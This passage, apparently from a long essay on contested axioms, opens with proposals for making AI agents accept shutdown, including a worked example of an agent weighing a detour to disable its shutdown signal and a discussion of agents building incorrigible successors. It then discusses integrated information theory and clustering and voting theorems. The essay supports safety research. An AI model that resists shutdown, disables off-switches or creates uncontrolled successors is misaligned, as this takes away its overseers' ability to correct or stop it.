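Thorstad compares this to arguing that you should not pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you haven't paid. The argument ignores how paying affects your chance of going to jail. A smoker who treats living to eighty as a fixed state makes a similar mistake. Thornley's agent ignores its effect on the columns by design.

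Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a game in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more steps. Suppose it can collect one coin in two steps and two coins in five. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets two coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length plays the short game half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100, and the possible loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins.

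In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents this way. They measure "Usefulness" by dividing the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Both agents get a perfect score. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense and think the expected number of coins captures that sense better.

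The developers can accept this loss because the training is, in Thornley's account, a third line of defence, in case they fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. In Thorstad's example, more coins are better for everyone. If the agent were collecting something we didn't want, its lack of interest in a longer game would be an advantage. But the developers have to accept the loss before they know which kind of agent they have. The loss should be small for tasks where people decide how long the agent runs. It could be large for a robot that has to recharge itself, if running out of power counts as shutdown.

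Hudson adds that the method may not even secure corrigibility. An agent that ignores how likely it is to survive a shutdown command may plan as though it were sure to survive, even if the chance is tiny.

### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

Hudson's own proposal, the corrigibility transformation, first appeared in 2025. It turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown, through channels the developers designate. First, it lets the agent refuse updates without losing any value, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice value to avoid them in another way. Second, it gives each action the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them.

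Suppose an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can go directly, or make a detour to disable the signal. With illustrative numbers and a bonus of 0.1:

| Action | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

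The agent now does best by going directly and accepting a shutdown if the signal comes. It maximizes only the reward for its current action, which it receives before carrying the action out. That reward is based on predictions about the future, so the agent can still behave as if it were planning.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The new goal performs as well as the original until someone requests an update, provided that the rest of the world reacts to both goals in the same way. The proof also requires every other way of preventing updates to have at least a small downside for the agent, since the agent has no reason to avoid one without a downside.

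The method resembles utility indifference but avoids the problem with the coin. The agent values the arm by what would happen if the arm pressed the button and the agent refused to shut down. The coin would still have landed tails, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues had suggested this kind of change. Thornley's first theorem also does not apply to the agent, because its reward depends on its action and not on what follows, so it is not indifferent to attempted button manipulation. Developers do not have to list every way the agent could interfere with the button, since all those that require it to give something up become less valuable to it for the same reason.

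Successors remain the weak point. Hudson extends the proof to cover them by penalizing any action that creates an agent without this property, but assumes we already know which actions those are. For now, Hudson suggests, developers could approximate this set by including any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. An agent could also disable its off-switch by accident, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. The conditions still don't include repairing the switch, which was on the original informal list.

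## Consciousness: the axioms of integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues present the axioms of integrated information theory (IIT) as truths about conscious experience that nobody can doubt, and infer from them which physical systems are conscious, to what degree and in what way. They thereby give themselves less freedom than researchers who define corrigibility, who can add a condition whenever they notice that their list leaves out something they want.

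Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Most neuroscientists who study consciousness look for the brain activity that accompanies it. Tononi and Koch argue that this research gives little guidance about whether newborns, octopuses or computers are conscious, because they differ too much from adults who can report their experiences. They propose starting from experience and asking what a physical system must be like to have it.

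### The axioms and the postulates

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) state six axioms and infer a postulate from each. A postulate is a condition on the substrate of an experience, which is the set of physical units (such as neurons) that the experience depends on.

| | Axiom: experience... | Postulate: the substrate... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | has cause–effect power: its units can change other things and be changed by them |
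| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | has this power over itself |
| Information | is specific: it is this one | in its current state, picks out one particular past state and one particular next state |
| Integration | is a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | does so as a whole, irreducible to separate parts |
| Exclusion | is definite: it is this whole, no more and no less | is one definite set of units, the one that is most irreducible |
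| Composition | has a structure of distinctions and relations | contains subsets of units with their own causes and effects, which overlap to form a structure |

Proponents of the theory give the example of waking from dreamless sleep and seeing a white wall, a bed and your body. You do not see the left side of the room separately from the right. The experience includes the scene in front of you but not the wall behind your head, and its parts are related, since you see your body on the bed.

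Albantakis and colleagues think this list is complete. They considered adding properties such as space, time and a sense of self, but rejected each because we can conceive of an experience without it. People also seem to have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

### What changed between versions

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) relied on just two properties of experience, that a very large number of different experiences are available to us and that each one is a unity. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) expanded the list to five axioms (existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion) and called them self-evident truths that need no proof.

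The 2023 version makes intrinsicality a separate axiom and weakens the axiom of information. Under the 2014 axiom, each experience differs in its own way from other possible experiences. Seeing pure darkness, for example, is what it is partly because it differs from seeing any frame of any film. Under the 2023 axiom, the experience is only "this one", and the comparison with alternatives has moved to the mathematics of the postulate.

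An axiom can be self-evident even if its wording later changes, since people can be certain of something and still struggle to express it. A change of content is harder to explain this way. If reflection were enough to establish the axioms, the theory's developers should not have needed years to decide whether to include the claim that each experience differs from others. Tononi and Koch were more cautious, describing the axioms as "assumptions about our own experience" and leaving open whether all five were valid, complete and independent of each other, although they repeat in their glossary that nobody can doubt them.

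In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) defend much of the theory. They consider exclusion a reasonable assumption but grant that it is not obvious from introspection. Exclusion determines which of many overlapping systems is conscious. A reasonable assumption can be a good premise, but conclusions that depend on it are less certain than the fact that experience exists.

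### Self-evident or informative

The philosopher Tim Bayne examined the five earlier axioms in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018). He found that none of them is both self-evident and a limit on what a theory of consciousness can say.

| Axiom | Reading that is hard to doubt | Stronger reading | Reason to doubt the stronger reading |
|---|---|---|---|
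| Existence | Consciousness is real | It depends only on what the subject is like internally | Some philosophers think it also depends on the subject's history or surroundings |
| Composition | Ordinary human experience has parts | Every experience has parts | A newborn's or a very simple creature's might not |
| Information | Each experience is the way it is | Having one experience requires being able to have a vast range of others | People who lose colour vision can still see light and dark |
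| Integration | Much of what we experience together forms wholes | Everything a subject experiences at one time is bound together in this way | Birdsong and a dull pain in the calves need not be |
| Exclusion | Some things are in an experience and others are not | Its contents are never vague | Seeing a tiger need not involve seeing an exact number of stripes |

The readings in the second column exclude hardly any theory. For example, everything is the way it is, whether or not it is conscious. Bayne adds that even the stronger reading of composition would make little difference, since every existing theory allows for experiences with parts.

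Albantakis and colleagues defend integration by arguing that when we try to imagine an experience that is not unitary, we end up imagining two experiences that are each unitary. This is a good answer to the example of birdsong and pain, which can belong to one experience without forming a single object. But it makes the axiom work like a rule for counting experiences, under which anything that is not unified counts as more than one. Counterexamples can't refute such a rule, because it leaves open whether a brain has one experience at a time or several.

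Hedda Hassel Mørch defended the axioms differently in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, arguing that an axiom need only be self-evident on introspection. Many philosophers who deny that consciousness is intrinsic do so because of a general theory of the mind, not because they introspected and found something different. Where people still disagree after introspecting, experiments on humans could help show who is right. The axioms would then justify extending the theory to animals and machines, where we have no accepted way of checking for consciousness.

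Bayne replied that introspection tells us what an experience is like, but not what reality must be like for us to have it. Even if introspection could show that human experience is always unified, it would give us no reason to think that an octopus's experience is too. This objection is hard to answer, because the axioms have to hold for every possible experience and we have examined only our own.

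Colin Klein suggested treating the axioms much as Hilbert treated those of geometry, as defining a class of models. Someone then has to connect the models to brains, and Klein thinks this connection has always been the theory's weak point.

Bayne would rather study consciousness the way doctors studied hepatitis. They began with symptoms that tend to occur together and eventually found the viruses responsible. Mørch objected that whatever underlies the human signs of consciousness will belong to many natural kinds, only some of which include octopuses and AI, and that the method does not tell us which kind matters. Bayne agreed that this is a serious problem.

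### From unity to causal power

Even if we accept every axiom, we still need a reason to accept the postulates. Bayne noted that the 2014 paper describes translating and formalizing the axioms, which suggests a deduction. But the axiom that experience is a whole doesn't mention neurons, so no postulate about neurons follows from it without further premises. Bayne found it more plausible to treat the step as an inference to the best explanation, like concluding from wet streets that it rained. Such an inference requires comparing the explanation with its rivals, which Bayne said IIT's developers had not done.

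The 2023 paper calls the step an "inference to a good explanation". Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, credit it with making explicit a logic that earlier versions had left unclear. The argument for the postulate of integration can be set out as follows:

1. Every experience is a whole that does not reduce to separate experiences.
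2. A world exists independently of our experience, and for something to exist physically is for it to have cause–effect power.
3. Each essential property of experience has a good explanation in a corresponding property of its substrate's cause–effect power.
4. So the substrate must have cause–effect power that does not reduce to the power of separate parts.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. A photograph can show a single scene even though its grains of ink do not influence each other. Defenders can reply that the scene is unified only for someone looking at it, whereas an experience is unified for itself. This reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out other explanations of unity. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a leading rival, something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. A supporter of this theory could say that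 an experience is unified because the same processes have access to all its contents. That would explain the first premise without requiring irreducible causal power, so the inference is only as strong as the case for preferring IIT's explanation.

The second premise is also more contentious than it looks. Cea and colleagues point out that, according to IIT, only conscious beings truly exist, so rocks and unconscious brain tissue exist only for an observer. This seems to conflict with the assumption of an independent world. They think the best solution is to read that assumption as the claim that other experiences exist besides one's own. Few people who accept that experience is unified would expect to be committed to this.

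### Two pairs of units

A much simplified example shows what integration requires. Suppose there are two pairs of units, where each unit can be 1 or 0, there is no noise, and nothing outside a pair affects it. In the first pair, each unit copies the other's state at every step, while in the second, each unit copies its own state.

If all four units are at 1, they stay at 1, and the pairs look identical. The difference appears only when we intervene by setting one unit in each pair to 0. The 0 then moves back and forth in the first pair but stays where it is in the second.

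To measure integration, we cut the connections between the two units and feed each severed connection a random value.

| | Each copies the other | Each copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are 1 at the next step | 1 | 1 |
| The same chance after the cut | 1/4 | 1 |
| Loss: p × log₂(p / p after the cut) | 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 | 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 |

The calculation for the previous step gives the same figures. The first pair therefore has an integrated information, or "small phi", of 2, so IIT implies that it is a single, barely conscious system. The second pair has a small phi of 0, so it cannot be one conscious system, though each unit might be one on its own.

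Even here, the answer depends on a convention. The theory measures a system by its weakest point, which it finds by comparing the loss from each cut with the greatest loss that a cut of that kind could cause. In the first pair, cutting only one of the two connections causes a loss of 1, and cutting both causes a larger loss. Each loss is the greatest possible for its kind of cut, so the two cuts tie, and the rules select the larger loss as the system's small phi.

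### How phi is calculated

For larger systems, the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a set of units, treat everything else as background, and find the probability of each next state given each present state.
2. Find the past state and the next state that the current state picks out most strongly.
3. Cut the set in every possible way and find the cut that does the least damage for its size. The damage, taking the smaller of the figures for the past and the future, is small phi.
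4. Repeat this for every overlapping set, and for every way of dividing matter into units and time into steps. Only the set with the highest small phi is conscious.
5. Within that set, measure how irreducible each subset's causes and effects are, and how they overlap. The sum of these values is phi.

In the theory, small phi determines which system is conscious, and big phi determines how conscious it is. The two can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues calculate that six units in a ring, each copying the one before with some noise, have a small phi of 1.74 and a big phi of 7.65. Six units with more varied connections have a big phi of 11,452, because 27 subsets of the units have their own causes and effects, and these overlap in more than 1.5 million ways.

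In step 4, the translation adds a lot to the exclusion axiom. The axiom is that an experience has definite borders. The postulate places those borders around the set of units with the highest small phi. The theory connects the two with a principle of "maximal existence", that what exists is what exists the most. In one example network, six units together have a small phi of 0.15, but four of them have 0.27 on their own, so according to the theory the four are conscious and the six together are not. If the connections to the other two units became strong enough, the four would stop being a separate conscious system, even if nothing had changed among them.

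Mørch has argued that this conflicts with intrinsicality, because whether a system is conscious would then depend on what surrounds it. Barrett and colleagues answer that intrinsicality requires only independence from an outside observer's point of view. This reading removes the contradiction, but the weaker axiom gives less support to the postulate that only a system's power over itself counts.

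The axioms also do not determine the formula for phi. In 2014 phi measured how much cutting a system changed its whole structure. In 2023 it became a sum over the parts of the structure, although the axioms had changed much less. One ingredient, the measure of information in the table above, does have a uniqueness proof. It is the only measure that meets three conditions, one of which is that adding units that contribute only noise must reduce it. As with any characterization theorem, a doubter can question the conditions. The authors acknowledge that some other choices, including how to treat the background and how to resolve ties, remain open.

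### Why a brain may have no phi

Albantakis and colleagues admit that nobody can carry out the full calculation for a realistic system, because the number of subsets and cuts grows too fast. Barrett and colleagues make the more basic objection that real physical systems have no well-defined number to calculate.

The first step requires the probability of the next state given only the present one. Suppose we record whether a neuron fires in each millisecond. A neuron that has just fired cannot fire again for a short time. If it is silent now, its chance of firing in the next millisecond depends on whether it fired shortly before, which its present state does not show. We could average over possible histories, but the answer would depend on how likely we took each history to be. Even if we treat all histories as equally likely, the average may not converge as we consider longer ones.

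The fourth step compares all descriptions, so a single coarse one with this kind of memory leaves the result undefined, even if a finer description records everything relevant in the present state. Continuous quantities cause another problem, because the method gives every state equal weight, which is impossible for a voltage with no fixed limits.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system. They also object when researchers say they have approximated it from brain recordings. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's because we can calculate how far apart their predictions are. Barrett and colleagues consider existing measures of brain activity only proxies for phi, just as gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living.

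### Conscious grids

Phi does have a value for idealized networks, and it is sometimes surprisingly high. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that simple, regular networks of logic gates can have a higher phi than a human brain if they are large enough, even though they do nothing intelligent. Aaronson took this as a refutation of the theory, but Tononi accepted the consequence and argued that even a flat grid of gates would be conscious.

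Tononi had a reason beyond consistency. In a grid, patches of neighbouring units have causes and effects that overlap in the same pattern as the regions we can distinguish in a visual scene. Much of the back of the human cortex is organized as a grid, and Tononi and Andrew Haun later used this pattern of overlap to explain why space feels extended. On their account, an idle grid would experience something like empty space. Barrett and colleagues count this as an achievement and note that no other major theory explains why space feels extended.

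They also try to make the result about the grid easier to accept. An idle grid never changes state, so its experience never changes, and that experience contains only space. If we describe consciousness by several quantities, such as average phi, how much the contents vary and how complex their structure is, the grid scores highly only on the first. But under the official theory, phi is the quantity of consciousness, so a large enough idle grid would still be more conscious than any person. The reply works only if we stop treating phi as that quantity, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. It also helps less with a grid whose gates keep switching, because the contents of its experience would vary.

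Whether the grid counts against the axioms depends partly on how much we trust our judgment about it. Aaronson wanted a theory to agree with common sense wherever common sense gives a clear answer. IIT's supporters also appeal to clear cases, as when they credit the theory with explaining why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness despite containing 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But patients who have lost most of their cerebellum can tell us that they feel no less conscious. A grid can't report anything, so the judgment that it is not conscious is weaker evidence. Still, defenders can't dismiss that judgment as mere intuition while relying on reflection to determine what every conceivable experience must be like.

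The conclusion that a grid is conscious depends on the formula for phi and the assumptions behind the postulates as well as on the axioms, so someone who is sure that grids are not conscious can keep all six axioms and reject the formula. The conclusion would count against an axiom only if it followed from every reasonable way of translating that axiom, and nobody has shown that. If the axioms only defined consciousness, we could call a grid conscious without knowing whether it feels anything.

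### The same behaviour without consciousness

Albantakis and colleagues describe three devices that count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate after the eighth. Each has three binary units and cycles through eight states in the same overall pattern, but their internal connections differ. The first has a phi of 21.01 and the second 3.64. In the third, one unit influences the other two but they do not influence it, so the device has a small phi of 0 and splits into three minimal systems. So according to IIT, devices that behave identically can differ in how conscious they are.

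The same reasoning applies to any feed-forward network, in which signals travel from input to output and never return. There are no return connections to cut, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and the network's small phi is 0. For any network with loops, we can build a feed-forward network that behaves in the same way. For example, a loop can keep a lamp on after someone presses a button. To get the same result over ten steps without a loop, we could send every input forward and light the lamp if any input so far was a press.

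Oizumi and colleagues presented such unconscious duplicates as a consequence of the theory. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used them as an objection, known as the unfolding argument. Experiments on consciousness depend on what people report or do. A feed-forward duplicate of a person would give the same reports, so no such experiment could distinguish the two, yet IIT implies that only the person is conscious. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT, like other theories that tie consciousness to causal structure, is either false or outside the reach of science.

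In *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem*, Ellia replies that the argument assumes a radical form of functionalism, the view that consciousness depends only on what a system does. Doctors cannot rely on this view when they assess unresponsive patients. Tononi and Koch mention patients who lie mute and still but can follow instructions by activating particular brain areas. It would be wrong to call these patients unconscious just because they do not move. Ellia also thinks the argument relies on too strict a notion of science.

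The patients who activate a brain area on request show that ordinary behaviour is not the only evidence of consciousness. But this activation is itself a response, and researchers learned to interpret it by studying people who can speak. The unfolding argument shows that no report could establish whether IIT is right about the duplicate, so we would have to rely on the axioms and their translation. The argument leaves IIT testable in humans, where a prediction about the brain can turn out to be wrong.

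The same is true of the theory's conclusion about computers. Albantakis and colleagues infer that a conventional computer could in principle do everything a conscious person does while experiencing nothing, or nothing like what we experience. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues examined this using a model of a basic stored-program computer that simulates another small system of logic units. The two were functionally equivalent, but by IIT's rules they did not have the same experience, regardless of what the simulated system did. Under IIT, a better program would therefore not give a computer experience like ours, although different hardware might.

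"Not conscious" needs qualification. Barrett and colleagues explain that, according to IIT, all matter belongs to some substrate of consciousness, though nearly always a tiny one. A computer would be a collection of such fragments with no substantial experience of its own. The conclusion about real computers is also extrapolated from small models, since phi is not well defined for physical chips. Functionalists have no new reason to accept it, because they already reject the premise that consciousness depends on causal structure rather than function.

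### What experiments have tested

The best-known evidence comes from stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response at many points on the scalp. The perturbational complexity index measures how hard the response is to compress. A response that stays near the site of the pulse compresses well, and so does one that spreads widely but looks the same everywhere. The index is high only if the response is both widespread and varied, which is roughly what we would expect from integration and information.

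The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in people who are awake and resting. Tononi and Koch reported that it had been high in every conscious person tested by 2015, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. IIT helped to inspire this useful result. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the index reflects at most two of the six axioms, and that the findings are arguably just as compatible with global neuronal workspace theory. Other proxies for phi often move in opposite directions when someone changes the same setting in a simple model, so success with one of them is weak evidence about phi itself.

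In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of IIT and of workspace theory had agreed in advance on the experiments and each theory's predictions. The researchers showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

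| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Areas at the back of the cortex carry information about what people see | They did, as did some frontal areas |
| IIT | Activity there lasts as long as the image | It did in some areas |
| IIT | Areas at the back stay synchronized while the image is visible | The researchers did not find lasting synchronization |
| Workspace | Frontal areas carry information about what people see | They did for some features but hardly at all for others |
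| Workspace | Frontal areas respond when the image appears and again when it disappears | The second response was mostly missing |

The missing synchronization is a failure for IIT, because its supporters had predicted synchronization beforehand. However, it counts most directly against their view of where and how the brain achieves integration. Barrett and colleagues note that the experiments did not measure integrated information, even by proxy. Someone could therefore keep the postulates and change the account of the brain. For the same reason, the successful predictions give the postulates only weak support.

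Another collaboration, INTREPID, aims to test a more distinctive claim. According to IIT, a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but a disabled neuron does not. In a five-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, switching one unit off lowers phi slightly from 22.26, whereas disabling it reduces phi to 3.35, even though the unit is off in both cases. If disabling already silent neurons changed what people experience, that would support the idea that experience depends partly on what neurons could have done. The test will be imperfect, because living neurons are never completely silent.

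Exclusion also has a testable consequence, at least in principle. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibres joining the two halves of the brain gradually became less effective, one experience would suddenly split into two. But it is unclear how anyone would detect the split, since one half of the brain produces most speech. No experiment so far bears on whether phi is the right measure of the amount of consciousness, or on whether grids are conscious and computers are not.

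This gap between the tests and the theory led to an angry dispute. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that news coverage of the Cogitate experiments had presented the theory as well supported when its core claims remained untested, and they worried about how the theory might affect decisions about coma patients and abortion. Critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues replied there that the dispute was a clash of two paradigms. Barrett and colleagues do not regard IIT's claim that consciousness is everywhere as a fault, since every account of how matter relates to experience has implausible consequences. "Pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for a theory whose supporters named a prediction in advance and saw it fail, although the critics are right that the prediction was not about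 phi.

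## How to test a contested premise

Supporters and critics of integrated information theory can agree on the value of phi for a small network and still disagree about the premises behind it. They can test a premise in several ways instead of just repeating that it is or isn't obvious. A theorem about sorting data into groups is a good case for trying these tests because its proof is short, few people have strong feelings about the subject, and researchers have argued over its premises for more than twenty years.

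### A theorem about clusters

A clustering program uses the distances between items to sort them into groups, called clusters. A shop might use one to look for types of customer. There is no accepted definition of a cluster, so *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proposed three axioms for clustering functions. A clustering function returns one partition (a division of the items into clusters) for every set of distances.

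- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: every partition is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if no distance within a cluster grows and no distance between clusters shrinks, the partition does not change.

No function satisfies all three. Richness requires that some set of distances puts every item into one cluster, and that another leaves every item on its own. We can divide the second set by a number large enough to make each distance smaller than its counterpart in the first. Scale invariance requires that every item still be on its own. But compared with the first set, the new distances have only shrunk within a single cluster, so consistency requires that every item be in one cluster.

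An example helps to judge an axiom such as consistency. Six houses stand along a road at 0, 10, 40, 50, 80 and 90 metres, and a clustering function sorts them into three pairs of neighbours. Suppose the last two houses were a kilometre further along. The distances within each pair would be the same and no distance between pairs would have shrunk, so consistency would require the same three pairs. Yet grouping the first four houses together and the last two separately would seem at least as natural. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) calls consistency "arguably the most contentious" of the three axioms.

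### Giving up one axiom at a time

With three or more items, any two of the axioms are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with versions of single linkage, a method that keeps joining the closest items or clusters until a stopping rule applies.

| Axiom given up | Stop joining when | Houses at first | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | three clusters are left | Three pairs | Three pairs |
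| Scale invariance | the next gap is more than 20 units | Three pairs | Three pairs |
| Consistency | the next gap is more than a quarter of the largest distance | Three pairs | Four and two |

Each rule shows what can happen when we give up an axiom. The first returns three clusters even when the data plainly contain two. The second depends on the units. If we measure in feet, neighbouring houses are 33 units apart, so the rule leaves all six separate. The third merges two pairs after a change that was supposed to confirm them as separate clusters, though many people would say that merging them is right.

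That is evidence against consistency but not proof, since someone who still sees three pairs will draw the opposite conclusion. The method can also mislead if the only rules left are ones nobody would use, like Gendler's variants of the Borda count. And the result can depend on the number of items. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that with two items, scale invariance and richness conflict even without consistency, because there is only one distance and rescaling can turn any value of it into any other.

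Weakening an axiom is often more informative than dropping it. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) blames richness, which does look excessive, since few users need a program that can return every possible partition. But even a much weaker version of richness can conflict with the other two axioms, because Kleinberg proved that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return both a partition and a finer version of it. If such a function ever sorts our houses into three pairs, it cannot return the four and the two for any positions.

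One compromise drops only the partition that leaves every item separate, and relaxes consistency so that clusters may split but not merge. These conditions are compatible with scale invariance, but they still rule out the hamlet.

### Searching for conflicts by computer

Twenty axioms can be combined in about a million ways, too many to examine by hand. Researchers therefore use SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once.

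In *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters demonstrate the method with three voters, three candidates and two conditions. A candidate whom a majority ranks first must win, and no voter may get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Each voter can rank the candidates in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, or profiles. Geist and Peters create 648 variables, one for each candidate in each profile, such as "A wins in profile 17". They then write the conditions as 12,048 short clauses about these variables. For example, if a voter who prefers A to B can turn profile 17 into profile 52 by misreporting, one clause is "B does not win in profile 17 or A does not win in profile 52."

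A typical solver tries a value for one variable, works out what this forces the others to be, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. If it finds values that satisfy every clause, they describe a voting rule that meets both conditions. If every attempt fails, no such rule exists. In this case the solver reported a contradiction in less than a second. A second program then looked for a small set of clauses that conflict with each other but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. It found nine, concerning just five profiles:

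| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Possible winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, by majority |
| 2 | A, B, C | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, by majority |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | B, by majority |
| 4 | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | Only B |
| 5 | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B | Nobody |

In profile 4, if A won, voter 2 could get C by switching to their ranking from profile 2. If C won, voter 1 could get B by switching to their ranking from profile 3. So B must win. In profile 5, if B won, voter 3 could get A by switching to their ranking from profile 1. If A or C won, voter 2 could get B, their favourite, by switching to their ranking from profile 4. So nobody can win in profile 5. A person can check the whole argument in a few minutes.

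A solver covers only a fixed number of voters and alternatives, so someone has to prove separately that the conflict persists for larger numbers. Tang and Lin (2009) did this for Arrow's theorem in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, showing that any larger counterexample would yield one with two voters and three alternatives. The proof removes an alternative by having everyone rank it last, and removes a voter by having that voter copy another voter's ranking. The solver then ruled out a counterexample of the smallest size in less than a second.

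Tang and Lin's program could also show which condition excludes the most social welfare functions. With two voters, three alternatives and no ties, there are 6³⁶ functions, or about 10²⁸. The Pareto condition on its own allows 6¹⁸ of them, about 100 trillion. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) on its own allows only 94. Two of these each copy one voter's ranking, two each reverse one voter's ranking, and the other 90 each return at most two different rankings, whatever the voters prefer. Tang and Lin conclude that IIA is mostly responsible for the impossibility and is too strong. The count supports the first claim better than the second, because a correct condition could also exclude nearly all functions.

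*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) searches 20 published axioms for conflicts. The axioms concern how to rank sets of items when you will receive one item from a set but have no idea which. One axiom, dominance, requires that adding an item better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Another, independence, requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new item to both does not reverse their order. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that these two harmless-sounding axioms conflict once there are six items.

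In about a day, the search found 84 minimal conflicts, meaning that each disappears if we remove any one axiom or reduce the number of items. The axioms included completeness and transitivity, so the search also tested assumptions that authors often build into the notation. It found that Kannai and Peleg's conflict at six items disappears if some sets may be incomparable. It also found a conflict in a set of axioms that a paper published in 2000 had claimed to be consistent.

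The search stopped at eight items, so it would have missed any conflict that requires more than eight. It could also test only the axioms it was given. Clustering is harder to search this way because distances can take infinitely many values, though the short proof above derives the conflict from only a small part of the richness axiom.

### Measuring how badly a rule fails

A voting rule violates IIA if it breaks the condition in one conceivable election, even if it never does so in a real one. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces this pass-or-fail test with two scores from 0 to 1.

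The first score measures stability. Each candidate is deleted from the ballots in turn, and the votes are counted again to see how many pairs of the remaining candidates have changed order. With five candidates, there are five deletions and each leaves six pairs, so at most 30 changes can occur. The score is 1 minus the fraction of possible changes that occur.

The second score begins with the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the result. If at least half agree even on that pair, the score is 1. If a smaller share M agrees, the score is M/(1 − M), which is 0 only if the result reverses a unanimous preference. These are the scores for a Scottish council election, Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022:

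| Rule | Changes out of 30 | Stability score | Agreement on the worst pair | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 | 0.93 | At least half | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 2 | 0.93 | At least half | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 31% | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 31% | 0.44 |

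All five rules put the same candidate, Cathy McEwan, first, so they differ only on the lower places. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count most often had the highest scores on both measures. This is useful evidence that its violations of IIA tend to be small in practice. But these elections used the single transferable vote, and voters and parties might have behaved more strategically under the Borda count.

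The second score, the majority score, also differs from Arrow's Pareto condition. That condition applies only when everyone agrees, which almost never happens in a real election, whereas the score measures how well a result follows majorities. Sana and colleagues prove a version of Arrow's theorem in which only a dictatorship always has a stability score of 1 and a majority score above 0. That theorem gives no reason to prefer a majority score of 1.00 to one of 0.44. The single transferable vote is designed to give sizeable minorities some of the seats, so it may score low because it is working as intended. Sana and colleagues avoid calling the two properties "fairness", partly because the properties can conflict with proportional representation.

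Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, used degrees differently, by scoring partitions instead of rules. One of their measures, the weakest link, divides the longest gap one has to cross within a cluster by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower scores are better. For the houses it gives:

| | Three pairs | Four and two |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 10/30 = 0.33 | 30/30 = 1 |
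| After the move | 10/30 = 0.33 | 30/1,030 = 0.03 |

The idea behind consistency is that a change which favours a partition should not make it worse. The partition into three pairs meets this requirement, because its score stays at 0.33. It stops being the best only because another partition now scores better. Kleinberg's axiom forbids that too, so it requires more than the idea that motivates it. If consistency requires only that the score not get worse, it can be satisfied together with scale invariance and a version of richness in which every partition except the two trivial ones scores best for some distances.

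This does not refute Kleinberg. A program that must return a single partition could choose the one with the best score, but with four or more items it would then violate his version of consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David show that we can keep the idea behind the axiom without accepting Kleinberg's formal statement of it.

### Asking people

If an axiom is a recommendation, it matters whether thoughtful people still accept it when it conflicts with their own choices. Savage still accepted his axiom after making the Allais choices, which violate it, but because he had written the axiom, his response may not show how others would respond.

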